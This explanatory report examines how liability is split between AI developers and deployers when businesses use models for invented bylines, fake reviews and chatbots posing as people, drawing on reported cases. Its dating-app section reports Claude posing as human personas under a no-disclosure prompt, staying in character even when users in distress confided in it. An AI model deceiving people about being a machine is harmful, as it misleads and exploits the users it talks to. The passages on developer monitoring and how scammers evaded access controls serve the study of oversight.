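# Developer and deployer responsibility when businesses use AI models to deceive

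## Developers, deployers and the deceptions at issue

A large language model is a computer program trained on a great deal of text to write new text in response to instructions. Few businesses that use these models train their own. Most rent access from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or buy a finished product from a firm that rents access itself. They use the models mostly for ordinary office work, but some have published articles under the names of people who do not exist, posted invented customer reviews, or answered customers through software presented as human staff. At least two companies are usually involved in such a deception, one that built the model and one that presented its output to the public. How much responsibility each should bear is a question for the law and for the rules that model companies write into their contracts.

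The developer is the company that trains a model and offers it to others. The deployer is the business that uses the model under its own name with readers, customers or users. An intermediary, such as a content vendor, app builder or reseller of access, often stands between them. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on the technology, calls the developer a "provider", but the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page also apply that word to a company that builds a system on someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name. A shop that builds a customer chatbot on a rented model is therefore a provider under the Act, although in ordinary speech it is a deployer.

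### From the model to the reader

Suppose a website publishes a buying guide to air purifiers signed "Laura Brandt", with a photograph and two lines about her twenty years of testing household appliances. Laura Brandt does not exist. The website bought the guide from a content vendor. The vendor produced it with a language model, which the vendor accessed through a cloud company that resells access.

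The developer trained the model long before anyone planned the air purifier guide, encouraging some kinds of behaviour and discouraging others, sometimes with the help of a published document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to treat operators, the businesses that build on its platform, and the users who talk to the resulting products. The developer writes nothing about the air purifier guide itself. It earns a fee based on how much text the model takes in and produces, which comes to a few cents for one article and is the same whether or not Laura Brandt exists.

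How the model is sold determines whether the developer can see the guide. For business customers with a direct account, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policy (the contractual rules on what customers may do with its models). These logs may include prompts and responses. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a similar period, with longer storage where enforcement requires it. If OpenAI approves, customers can keep their content out of the logs, but they then become responsible for their own users' compliance. Under the strictest setting, described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a monitoring system with customers that searches for patterns across requests, but its staff receive only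 the category and severity of the suspected misuse.

The vendor in the example bought access to the model through a cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells many developers' models through its Bedrock service, and AWS's *Data retention* says that it does not pass customers' prompts or outputs on to the developer. AWS may run its own abuse detection and can suspend a customer, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Its staff may read flagged traffic for a few models, but it stores nothing for some others, including Claude Opus 4.8. The developer of the model behind "Laura Brandt" may therefore be able to read her guide only by visiting the website, as anyone can.

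The vendor tells the model to write in the first person, mention years of testing and sign as Laura Brandt. These instructions typically sit in a system prompt, which accompanies every request and which the end user normally does not see. The vendor can read the output, knows what it is for, and earns a fee per article or a share of the sales it brings in. There can be several layers of such instructions. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, points out that every organisation in the supply chain can add its own instructions and can see only those.

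The website's publisher decides to run the guide. It sees the finished text, knows its readers, and collects the advertising money and the commission when someone clicks through and buys. It may never have seen the prompt or known there was one. Sports Illustrated's disputed product articles of 2023, for instance, came from an outside vendor. EU law gives some weight to this lack of involvement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not count a company as a deployer if it merely commissions an advertising agency and has no control over whether or how the agency uses AI. But the publisher is still the business whose name the public trusts, and it has deployed the text in the ordinary sense of the word.

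The reader sees only the page. She did not write the model's instructions and may not suspect that a model was used. She is also the only person in the chain who bears a loss without earning anything.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes this narrowing of view with the term "accountability horizon", which Cobbe and colleagues discussed in 2023. Companies see little beyond the partners they have contracts with. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software industry association BSA, concludes that duties should follow roles, because developers generally lack information about how others deploy their tools, intermediaries know what they changed, and deployers know the facts of the use and often deal with the consumer directly. This describes the air purifier case well enough, but the argument treats what each company can currently see as fixed, when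 contracts decide much of it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has generally required 30 days' data retention for use of its most capable models, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The policy is aimed at jailbreaks, espionage and extortion rather than product reviews, and Bedrock customers' data still stays with AWS. But a developer that can set this condition for one purpose could set it for another, though customers would lose some privacy.

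A chatbot has the same chain behind it, but the deceived person takes part in the conversation. A customer who types a question to a shop's chatbot can also ask whether they are talking to a person. The reader of an article or review never interacts with the model, so a developer who wants the model to refuse in those cases can train it only on the deployer's or vendor's words.

### Bylines, reviews and chatbots

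Using AI is not in itself the deception in any of these practices. What people get wrong is a fact about a person.

A fabricated byline is an author's name, often with a photo and biography, for a person who does not exist. It misleads because readers judge a text partly by its author. They might trust a review of air purifiers because the reviewer claims twenty years of testing appliances, but the reviewer and the experience are invented. A pen name need not mislead in this way. A columnist who tells readers that her name is assumed has still lived through what she describes, and her editor knows how to reach her. Accountability also matters under the EU's labelling rule for AI-written text on matters of public interest. The European Commission exempts a text from the label if a human has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility, and it wants the responsible party's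 identity and contact details to be easy to find. An invented author such as Laura Brandt cannot hold that responsibility, but her publisher can, so an article with a fabricated byline could apparently go without an AI label.

A fake review is a review or testimonial that does not reflect a real customer's experience. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, included with the agency's *Warning Letter* (2025), prohibits reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. Whether AI wrote the review is not one of these criteria. A buyer who hated a blender can have a chatbot put the complaint into good English and the review is still genuine, while a shop owner who writes a five-star review by hand in a customer's name has posted a fake.

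An undisclosed chatbot is an automated system that a business leads or allows people to mistake for a human. The business might give it a first name, a staff photograph and a typing delay, or simply say nothing where customers expect a person. A label corrects the false belief if people see it. The European Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, or a vague word such as "assistant". It would excuse a missing label only where there is almost no doubt that the other party is a machine. A clearly labelled bot can have a name and good manners without deceiving anyone about what it is. A human agent who checks and sends replies that a model drafted does not need a label, but the mere possibility that a human could have stepped in does not count as review.

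### Intended deception and model error

A chatbot can give customers false information even when it is labelled as a chatbot, and it matters a good deal whether the business wanted that. In one hypothetical case, a mattress shop deliberately has a model write forty five-star reviews, each from a different imaginary buyer, and posts them. In another, a garden-tool shop gives its labelled chatbot the correct warranty terms, but a customer using it receives a promise of ten years of cover instead of two, which the shop did not want.

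When the problem is error, developer and deployer mostly want the same thing, a more accurate model and better testing, and the deployer may well know less than the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons why a business at the end of the supply chain can be unaware of a risk: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, or do not realise that they created the risk, or it arises only when several companies' components are combined. These reasons do not excuse the mattress shop, which knows everything relevant. Greater accuracy does not help its customers either, because a more capable model will write more convincing fake buyers unless it refuses.

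Some cases fall in between. Suppose a business names its chatbot Emma but doesn't instruct it on what to say when a customer asks whether Emma is a person, and the model answers yes. That is arguably an error on the first day, but after six months of complaints it looks like a choice. Lawyers deal with this through constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a company that had reason to know. The FTC rule applies this standard to businesses that buy reviews or spread testimonials about their own products, and covers those that "knew or should have known" of the falsehood. Intent can also differ among the parties to one deception. The vendor who invented Laura Brandt meant to deceive, while the publisher may have been careless or may have preferred not to ask.

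### Three kinds of responsibility

If a company is liable to victims, a court can order it to compensate them. The claimant usually has to prove a loss, and often fault as well. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to manufacturers of defective software and components. In principle, this could cover a model developer, but it is less clear that a model is defective when it writes a persuasive fake review for a customer who asked for one.

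Duties owed to a regulator do not depend on a victim coming forward. The FTC can ask a court for civil penalties of up to $53,088 for each violation of its review rule, even if no mattress buyer complains. These penalties do not compensate the buyers.

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, describes usage policies as legally binding because developers write them into their terms of service or model licences. Sanctions include limits on queries and account bans. These obligations are private, and the deceived reader is not a party to the contract. The contract gives the developer a right to act against its customer, but that right does not amount to a duty to the public to do so. Developers also sign separate contracts with cloud companies and other resellers, and Klyman found it unclear how far those agreements alter the policy.

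One act can have all of these consequences at once. The mattress shop risks claims from buyers, a penalty from the FTC and the loss of its account with the developer. The tool shop may owe its customer the longer warranty without having broken any usage policy. A deception may also have none of these consequences. The owner of a small recipe site might invent a grandmother to sign the recipes and run a model on a home computer under a licence without restrictions. If the recipes work, there may be no loss to compensate, no interested regulator and no contract to breach, even though the site has misled its readers.

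The developer's contract is much harder to enforce once the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone can then copy and run them. The licence may still forbid deceptive uses, but the developer has no account to close and no logs to read, so it would have to find the user and sue. A cloud company that hosts such a model can cut off its own customers, but no supplier can cut off a business that runs the model on its own machines.

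### What each kind of evidence can show

Reported cases can establish that a practice happened and sometimes who did what along the chain. They are a poor guide to frequency, because journalists and plaintiffs find only the deceptions that somebody noticed. To estimate frequency, researchers run detection software over large collections of reviews or articles. Detectors make mistakes, though, and a machine-written review may be genuine, as in the blender complaint. Detectors also can't show what the business intended. Experiments can isolate causes, for example by testing whether customers buy less once they learn that they are dealing with a bot. They can also test whether a model will write a fake review on request. But the settings are artificial, and companies soon replace the models that researchers tested.

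Developers' enforcement records cover only the abuse that the companies caught and chose to publish. A count of closed accounts may rise because abuse rose or because detection improved, and outsiders can't tell which. The overturn rate, meaning the share of appeals against account bans that succeed, gives some indication of wrongful bans, but only among customers who appealed. Rulings decide who was responsible on one set of facts, and settlements often leave even that undecided because the company admits nothing. Statutes set out duties, sometimes years before any regulator enforces them. Economic theory is the only one of these sources that directly addresses how liability ought to be divided. It predicts what developers and deployers would do under a given rule, based on assumptions about who can prevent the harm cheaply, who knows what, and who is able to pay. The cases, measurements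 and records can inform those assumptions.

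## Reported cases: articles under invented authors

On 27 November 2023 the technology news site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated, an American magazine then run by The Arena Group, had published product reviews under the names of people who did not exist. One of these invented authors, Drew Ortiz, had a biography describing weekends of camping, hiking and visits to his parents' farm, which RealClearInvestigations' *Sports Illustrated Published Articles by Fake, AI-Generated Writers* (2023) reproduces. Futurism found no social media account for him and no articles by him elsewhere, but it found his photo for sale on a website that sells AI-generated headshots, captioned "neutral white young-adult male with short brown hair and blue eyes". The Daily Beast's *Sports Illustrated Reportedly Used AI-Generated Authors* repeats Futurism's finding that new invented authors regularly replaced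 old ones.

When Futurism asked about them, every author with a generated portrait disappeared from the magazine's website. Arena gave no explanation until the story was out. In a statement that evening, published by Poynter, it called the allegation of AI-generated articles inaccurate. It said that the reviews were licensed from an outside vendor, AdVon Commerce, and that it had already been reviewing its relationship with the vendor. According to Bauder (2023), *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*, Arena also said that AdVon had promised that humans wrote and edited everything, that AdVon's writers had used pen names without Arena's approval, and that the partnership was over.

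AdVon never disputed that the authors' names were false or that software had made their portraits. Futurism's anonymous sources said a language model had also written reviews, which AdVon denied, and that dispute was not resolved. It hardly matters to a reader who trusted Ortiz's advice on tents. Santa Clara University's *Authenticity in the AI content era will not come cheap* locates the deception in the author pages, which presented each invented person as a "Product Reviews Team Member". But the dispute greatly affects how responsibility is divided, because if humans wrote every word, the only AI developer with any connection to the case is whoever made the portrait generator.

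### AdVon and its other clients

In May 2024 Futurism published a longer investigation of AdVon (text on downes.ca), with firmer evidence than the first story, including two of the company's own training videos. In one, a manager uses AdVon's publishing system to open "Best Yoga Mats", an article for another client, the magazine Yoga Journal. The listed author is Damon Ward, whose byline also appeared on reviews in Sports Illustrated and whose portrait was for sale on a headshot site. The article's source field contains the word "AI".

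In the other video, the manager demonstrates an in-house tool called MEL. She types a headline, "Best Bicycles for Kids", pastes in links to Amazon products, and clicks buttons that generate the review's introduction, awards, advantages and drawbacks. She tells staff to keep regenerating any passage that makes no sense until they get something usable. She says the aim is for the result to sound as if a human wrote it.

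Former workers described the same process. One had written reviews for a few pennies a word, then corrected MEL's drafts for less, and lost the job once the tool no longer needed corrections. Another recalled that articles about a basketball product and a garden game would get different "writers", whose biographies and pictures were ready in advance. This is hard to reconcile with the pen-name explanation, because AdVon's staff attached the names to articles by product category and used the same name at several publications. Two workers said they had never touched the products.

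AdVon's account changed during the reporting. Its president, Eric Spurling, first said that the company used AI only for retailers, in a division separate from its work for publishers. After Futurism described the MEL video to the company, Spurling acknowledged that it also used AI for some publishers, but said it had never done so for Sports Illustrated. AdVon's lawyers added that MEL was not used for content before 2023, but Futurism dates the video of the yoga mat article to December 2022.

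The lawyers also supplied editing histories as proof of human authorship. In one, a 2,200-word guide to volleyballs for Sports Illustrated appeared in five minutes, or 440 words a minute, well above the typing record of 300 that Futurism cites. The lawyers replied that writers often paste in text from another program. That is true, but the pasted text could have been written by a person or a machine. The history of the original draft could have shown which, but AdVon did not provide it. The videos and the workers' accounts are strong evidence that AdVon sold machine-written reviews under false names to some publishers. It probably did the same for Sports Illustrated, but that is an inference from how it worked for other publishers.

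AdVon's main defence was that publishers decide how much AI goes into their content and can choose none. If so, the publishers share the blame for the machine-written text. Outside Inc, which owns Yoga Journal, said it had not known AdVon was using AI. Each company benefits from its own account, and only the contracts or correspondence could show which is right. Even if AdVon is right, a publisher that agreed to AI-written text did not thereby agree to invent an author such as Damon Ward.

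Futurism found the invented authors at clients including Us Weekly, Hollywood Life and the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper group McClatchy deleted hundreds of pieces by at least 14 of them from more than 20 papers, including the Miami Herald. One video appeared to show tens of thousands of articles for over 150 publishers, and Indicator put the number at between 10,000 and 90,000 reviews. Five microwave reviews in a South Carolina newspaper started discussing conventional ovens and gave buyers the potentially harmful advice that aluminium foil was fine.

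McClatchy stopped working with AdVon after Futurism sent it questions. The Los Angeles Times and Outside had already done so, and both cited the poor quality of the work rather than the false authors. Other publishers, including USA Today, still seemed to be running AdVon's material in May 2024. By then, many of the false names had been replaced with the names of people who seemed to exist. Two of the new names matched those of the wife and mother of AdVon's chief executive, and one of the two women told Futurism she had used a pen name for privacy.

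AdVon's founders also ran a business called SellerRocket, which charged Amazon sellers a fee when their products appeared in these publications. SellerRocket staff said in promotional videos that shoppers trust a recommendation more when it seems to come from an independent publisher. Techdirt's *The Real Money In Modern ‘Journalism’ Now Involves Filling The Internet* cites The Verge's investigation for the point that undisclosed payments of this sort would violate the FTC Act, the main US consumer protection statute. Whether a vendor like AdVon could be liable as a supplier, alongside the publisher, is a separate legal question.

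It is difficult to say how much the scandal harmed Arena. The company fired its chief executive and lost the rights to Sports Illustrated, and by May 2024 its shares had fallen by about two thirds, but the scandal may not have caused these events. In the third quarter of 2025, Arena made a net profit of $6.9 million, according to Dupré (2026), in *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically*. A year later, under the new name Paradium.AI, it lost $3.6 million in the quarter. The company blamed a fall in traffic from Google and other sites. It now sells AI content tools.

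### Publishers that invented their own staff

Unlike Arena, Brown Brothers Media, a company run by three Australian brothers, had no vendor to blame. It bought established websites and filled them with AI-generated articles. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) puts the number at many thousands a month. Former insiders told Dupré and Christian that the company dismissed a large part of its writing staff in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. In 2025 it boasted of more than 50 million page views a month across its network.

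One purchase was Space Daily, a news site more than thirty years old. Its new authors supposedly included "Dr. Katherine Chen", a NASA engineer for fifteen years, and "Dr. James Whitfield" of the European Space Agency. The agency told Tangermann that it had no record of Whitfield ever working there (*A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, 2026). Brown Brothers then conceded that until May 2026 its bylines "did not identify real people" and that some credentials were false. Such admissions are rare in these cases, and this one settles the question of intent, which Arena and AdVon left open by blaming each other.

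The confession did not cover the text of the articles, and the company kept publishing. Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists*, which counts more than 50 invented personas, says that articles continued to appear under an "editorial team" label or under real people's names, faster than those people could have written them. An "editorial team" byline invents no one and is a smaller lie than a false NASA career, but it can still conceal that no editor was involved. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company had stopped publishing by 30 September, at least for the time being.

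Clickout Media, a marketing agency that specialises in search rankings, did much the same after taking over the video game sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. In February, Waugh (2026) reported in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* that the network had dismissed perhaps 20 people and introduced writers such as "Brian Merrygold" and "Callum Mercer", with false photographs and biographies. Staff at Videogamer said that AI-written casino articles began appearing there in late 2025. Readers came to these sites for journalists they knew, and the new owner used their trust to send them to gambling companies.

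### Freelancers who deceived editors

Publishers are sometimes deceived too. In 2025 Wired published an article by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard and later removed it. Business Insider also removed work it had published under her name. In 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, admitted to running an AI-written column by another invented author. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, the outlet suspected nothing until the columnist's invoice arrived in a different name, and Wired had caught Blanchard in the same way. This check works only when an invented author has to invoice the publisher. Arena dealt with AdVon, so it never received an invoice from Drew Ortiz.

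Editors have begun to examine pitches more closely. *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, followed up a suspicious pitch and found a freelancer who had placed fake stories with major newsrooms. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, an editor at a science publication describes an influx of AI-written pitches.

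Waugh (2026) reported in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* that several technology sites removed articles by cryptocurrency writers in September 2026 after failing to confirm that the writers existed. Entrepreneur, Forbes and CIO had all run articles under such bylines. Rijo (2026) reported in *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* that two agencies named as the writers' employers denied employing them, and that the number of unverified finance writers had passed eight. These writers may be invented, or real people with false CVs, and some could be genuine authors who do not want to talk to reporters.

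### Real names on articles their owners did not write

Ben Touati left Esports Insider in March 2026. Months later, 28 casino articles appeared under his name on its German-language sites, and he says he wrote none of them. *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the trade publication Press Gazette identified the articles as AI-generated. In 2024, the new owner who had revived TUAW, a defunct blog about Apple products, put the name of former TUAW writer Christina Warren on new articles beside a portrait of somebody else. After reporters asked questions, the name became "Mary Brown" but the portrait stayed, according to Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds*.

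Falsely crediting an article to a real person deceives readers in the same way as inventing an author, perhaps more effectively, because a search turns up a real career. It also harms the person named. Touati and Warren can lose professional standing over work they never saw, but unlike Drew Ortiz, who was invented, they can complain about it.

### Who could have stopped it

The table lists five of the cases. The "who knew" entries are the least certain because they depend mostly on what the companies later admitted.

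| Case | Who chose the deception | Who knew | Who could have stopped it | Who exposed it | What it cost those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports Illustrated, 2023 | AdVon, by Arena's account | AdVon's managers and some of its workers; Arena says it learned only afterwards | Arena, by checking the authors on its own site | Futurism, with anonymous insiders | AdVon lost several clients; Arena fired its chief executive and lost the title, for reasons that may go beyond the scandal |
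| Brown Brothers Media, up to May 2026 | The publisher | The publisher | The publisher; Google, by sending it fewer readers | Dupré and Christian, with former insiders | Mass deletions and a halt in publishing |
| Margaux Blanchard, 2025 | Whoever was behind the name | Apparently nobody at the publications | Editors, by checking identity before publication | Wired, through a payment query | Removal of the articles; no other penalty is known |
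| Clickout Media's invented writers, 2026 | The publisher | The publisher; former staff noticed the AI articles | The publisher; Google | Waugh, with former staff | No penalty specifically for the false writers is known |
| Ben Touati's byline, 2026 | Someone at the publisher, apparently | Unclear; Touati found out later | The publisher, by retiring his byline | Touati and Press Gazette | None known |

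Arena's position is the hardest to judge. The invented authors' biographies were on its own website, their photos were publicly for sale, and the listed names kept changing. An editor who tried to telephone one of them would have discovered that the person did not exist. This seems to support a finding of constructive knowledge, meaning that Arena should have known, whatever its managers actually believed.

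Google appears twice in the table as a source of readers, and search traffic made most of these schemes profitable. When Futurism first approached it about Brown Brothers, Google offered a generic comment and took no lasting action that the reporters could see. That seemed to change once the investigation was public. Google had also removed Esports Insider from search results as a penalty. Esports Radar links this penalty to aggressive gambling promotion rather than false authors, and says that Clickout responded by starting redundancy proceedings for the site's staff and freelancers. The penalty therefore hit journalists who had done nothing wrong hard, while the parent company could still earn from its other sites. Press Gazette's *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* puts Clickout's turnover at £40 million in the year to September 2024 and cites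 a former employee's estimate of up to 300 sites.

### Model developers in these cases

No public report appears to describe a model developer closing an account, issuing a warning or even opening an inquiry over any of these bylines. In most of these cases, nobody outside the business seems to know which model it used.

AdVon is a partial exception. One of its engineers, who joined in 2021, claimed on LinkedIn to have improved content with OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. This does not establish that MEL ran on them, and the engineer may have been working on the retailers' side of the business. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2, so AdVon could have run it without an account. GPT-3 and GPT-4 ran only on servers controlled by OpenAI or its partner Microsoft, so whichever company served AdVon could in principle have seen the requests. But a request for the advantages of a vacuum cleaner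 would have looked innocent. According to the workers, staff added the false author after the text was finished, so the model may never have received the name Damon Ward.

AdVon also advertised a "close working partnership" with Google when it launched a product-listing tool for retailers on Google's cloud service. Google did not answer Futurism's questions about the relationship. Nothing connects the tool to the invented reviewers.

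One report, Landymore's *Pressing Matter*, does name a developer. It describes "purported" links between OpenAI and an AI-driven news site called The Wire by Acutus. The links are so far only alleged. If they were confirmed, OpenAI would have an interest in the publication itself, and the usual division between developer and deployer would no longer apply.

### What case reports can establish

Journalists can often prove that an author does not exist by finding the portrait for sale, asking the supposed employer and recovering the deleted biography from a web archive. With an insider's help, they can also learn who did what inside a company, such as how AdVon's staff assigned names to reviews, which no survey of published articles could have revealed. Proving that a model wrote a given text is harder. The best evidence would be the developer's logs, which reporters cannot obtain and which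 would mostly be gone by the time a story appeared.

Many of the sources are former workers who lost their jobs to the software, so they have an interest in how the story is told, and they are often anonymous. Futurism disclosed that its parent company did business with AdVon, though it reported no interference. Much of the coverage of Sports Illustrated and Brown Brothers goes back to Futurism's investigations, so the number of outlets can overstate how much independent evidence there is. The evidence on Clickout is broader, because Aftermath spent eight months on its own investigation and spoke to more than two dozen current and former employees. Occasionally a report is itself fabricated. The blog post *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* admits to having believed a story about a company that bought struggling newspapers and replaced their staff with AI. An AI-generated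 site had invented the story.

Selection bias in the reported cases is a bigger problem than any single error. AdVon apparently served more than 150 publishers, yet the scandal is remembered as the Sports Illustrated scandal because a famous magazine has readers who care and a staff union that protests. Wired reporter Kate Knibbs began with the fate of The Hairpin, a much-loved defunct blog, and ended up with a single entrepreneur in Serbia who ran over 2,000 sites, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. If The Hairpin had not been so well liked, his other sites might have gone unnoticed. The known cases also overrepresent careless deceivers, who bought stock faces or sent invoices in the wrong name. A small publisher that generated a unique portrait and edited the text properly would probably not have been caught. Even a yearly count of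 scandals would partly measure how hard reporters were looking.

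## Reported cases: chatbots presented as people

The best-documented case of chatbots posing as people comes from a developer that reviewed its own logs, a source unavailable to reporters on the byline scandals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles were characters whose messages Claude wrote. Anthropic does not name the studio and refers to the network by an internal label, GTG-15001.

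### How the dating apps worked

During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for them, close to two a second around the clock. About 117 people could have typed that many if each sent a message every twenty seconds for eight hours a day, with no days off, so the model mostly saved the studio wages.

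Users swiped through the profiles, and each match or message used part of an allowance they could top up with in-app coins. The system prompt instructed Claude never to disclose that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move every relationship through the same stages. The studio's own software faked likes and profile visits. It also tracked which users had started to suspect a bot, so the studio cannot claim it didn't know what its users believed.

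The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio recruited them by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and time they followed a user back on social media. It mainly used them to appear on camera when a user had doubts. Much of their text also came from a model, a small one from another company that suggested three replies for the worker to choose from. Tapping a reply overrode any that Claude was already preparing, so Claude could apparently answer for the real people as well. A user who had just seen a woman wave on a video call had good reason to believe she was real, but a model might still have written the messages that followed.

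Anthropic (2025) had already listed a romance-scam bot among its cases, a service on the messaging app Telegram that drafted dating messages for other scammers. In the 2026 network, by contrast, Claude's replies went to most users without passing through a person.

The table sets out who did what. Its last column follows from each party's role, and Anthropic confirms only parts of it.

| Party | Part in the network | What it could see |
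|---|---|---|
| The studio | Designed the apps, wrote the prompts, took the money | Everything |
| Gig workers | Made video calls, followed users back, picked replies | Their own chats; Anthropic does not say whether they knew about the bots |
| Anthropic | Supplied the model that wrote the personas' messages and helped to build the apps | Prompts, conversations and coding requests, spread over many accounts |
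| Developer of the small language model | Supplied reply suggestions, ratings of faces for attractiveness, and screening of photos and voices | Fragments of chats and some photos, if it hosted the model |
| Developer of an image-editing model | Supplied the personas' pictures | Requests for portraits, if it hosted the model |
| Resellers of access | Passed the studio's requests on to Claude | Possibly the requests |
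| Apple and Google | Distributed the apps | The apps and how the studio described them, but not the prompts |

Only the studio knew how it was using the different developers' models together. A request to touch up a portrait or suggest a friendly reply is usually harmless, so it would be hard to judge any one developer's share of the blame from what it supplied without first establishing how the outputs were combined. Anthropic says it passed its findings to the other AI companies, and details of the apps to Apple and Google.

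### What a single exchange reveals

According to Anthropic, the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Suppose two apps both tell a model to be Maya, a 29-year-old nurse in Denver who loves hiking, and to stay in character. The first app tells its users that every character is a computer program, and they pay to flirt with Maya much as they might pay for a novel. The second promises real singles. The model receives the same instructions from both apps, and the same question about how Maya's shift went. The second Maya is a fraud because of a line in the app's advertising. The model never receives that line, the price of the coins or the mix of profiles in the feed.

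This is a fair point, but the studio's prompt gave more reason for suspicion than Maya's because it forbade the personas to disclose that they were automated. An honest companion app needs that instruction less, since its users already know they are talking to a chatbot, although a designer might include it to protect the fiction. Together with the instruction to deflect video calls, the ban on disclosure should at least have made a careful reader wonder what the studio had told its users.

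Claude answered in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic does not give the size of the sample or the number of users who asked outright whether they were talking to a machine. The second figure matters most, because staying in character while discussing hiking trails is a smaller lie than answering "yes, I'm real" to a worried user. Researchers have asked models directly whether they are machines in controlled tests.

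A few of the sampled exchanges reflect worse on Anthropic, because the harm was visible in them even without knowing about the coins or the advertising. Users told a persona about a serious illness or acute distress. Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, the working text that a model produces before its answer, but still answered in persona. Closer monitoring might have caught these exchanges sooner, but the more basic failure seems to be in training, which is the developer's job alone.

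The pattern is much easier to spot across thousands of conversations, where the same stages and the same ban on disclosure appear under thousands of different names. Anthropic makes a similar observation about an unrelated case, a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods whose requests for quotes and tender documents each looked mundane. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps. Anthropic refers to the studio's developer documentation, which it may well have seen in those coding sessions, and an app's code can reveal things that a chat does not, such as a function for flagging suspicious users.

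It is less clear when Anthropic noticed the pattern. The count covers April and the findings appeared in September, but Anthropic does not say when it began investigating or when it imposed the bans. The studio had been evading both the app stores' reviews and Anthropic's access rules, and most of its accounts belonged to reseller networks that Anthropic says it often shuts down through general checks for account abuse. Those checks detect illegitimate accounts regardless of how they are used. If they caught this studio, Anthropic found out that it was deceiving 25,000 users only after detecting the account abuse. A studio in a permitted country, with one properly registered account and the same prompt, might have operated for much longer.

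### A scam that kept its books in ChatGPT

Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had described a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis, which targeted Indonesian men and very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers wrote advertisements with ChatGPT and placed them on social media using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The advertisements led to a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot ran through OpenAI's API, which lets customers' own software send requests to a model. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram.

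On Telegram, human staff took over part of the work, using ChatGPT to draft and translate messages, while other replies were automated. The receptionist character eventually handed the target to a "mentor". The mentor pressed him to complete a series of tasks that cost money, such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit, ending with the largest demand, which the scammers called the "kill".

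On their own, the receptionist's chats might have passed for adult entertainment, but OpenAI could see much more because the scammers also used ChatGPT to run their office. They asked for daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end. They had it translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and asked for help connecting their software to the API. A few users identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Anthropic reports no evidence this explicit from the dating studio.

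OpenAI's ability to detect the scam therefore depended a good deal on how careless its customers were. If they had kept their books in a spreadsheet, OpenAI would have seen only a flirtatious chatbot receptionist and requests to translate love letters, and would have had to infer the rest. It also had to connect the ChatGPT accounts with the API customer, since neither showed the entire scheme. OpenAI banned both but does not say how long the scam had been running by then.

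OpenAI also thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people engaged. The social media companies that sold them could therefore have stopped the scheme too, probably earlier than OpenAI could, because the false offer was in the advertisement itself.

Outside investigators can find some of these networks without access to anyone's logs. In *Fauxmantic Overtures*, a report for Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, le Roux (2026) examined 26 dating-themed websites and the AI-made pictures and videos that drew people to them. The pictures often had visible flaws, and the sites led to a smaller set of scam domains. An investigator can collect all this from public pages, but can't use them to prove whether a person or a model writes the messages people receive after signing up.

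### When the developer tells the story

Almost everything known about the Chinese studio comes from Anthropic, whose product and reputation were at stake. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), published the next day, cautioned that no third party had verified the findings and that Anthropic had not disclosed the studio's name or any losses or police complaints. Anthropic published the names of ten of the apps, including ROMI and LUMA, and some web addresses, which outsiders can check.

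Other sources do not establish the size of the harm either. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* cites Anthropic's figures alongside FBI data, according to which US losses to romance scams rose 38% last year to nearly $1 billion. Nothing links any particular part of that sum to these apps. Their users may have lost a few dollars each on coins, or much more.

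Anthropic also chose the case, and it says its case studies are the most notable and novel examples it has found, not typical misuse. A network with 4,700 personas therefore does not show what the average deceptive chatbot is like.

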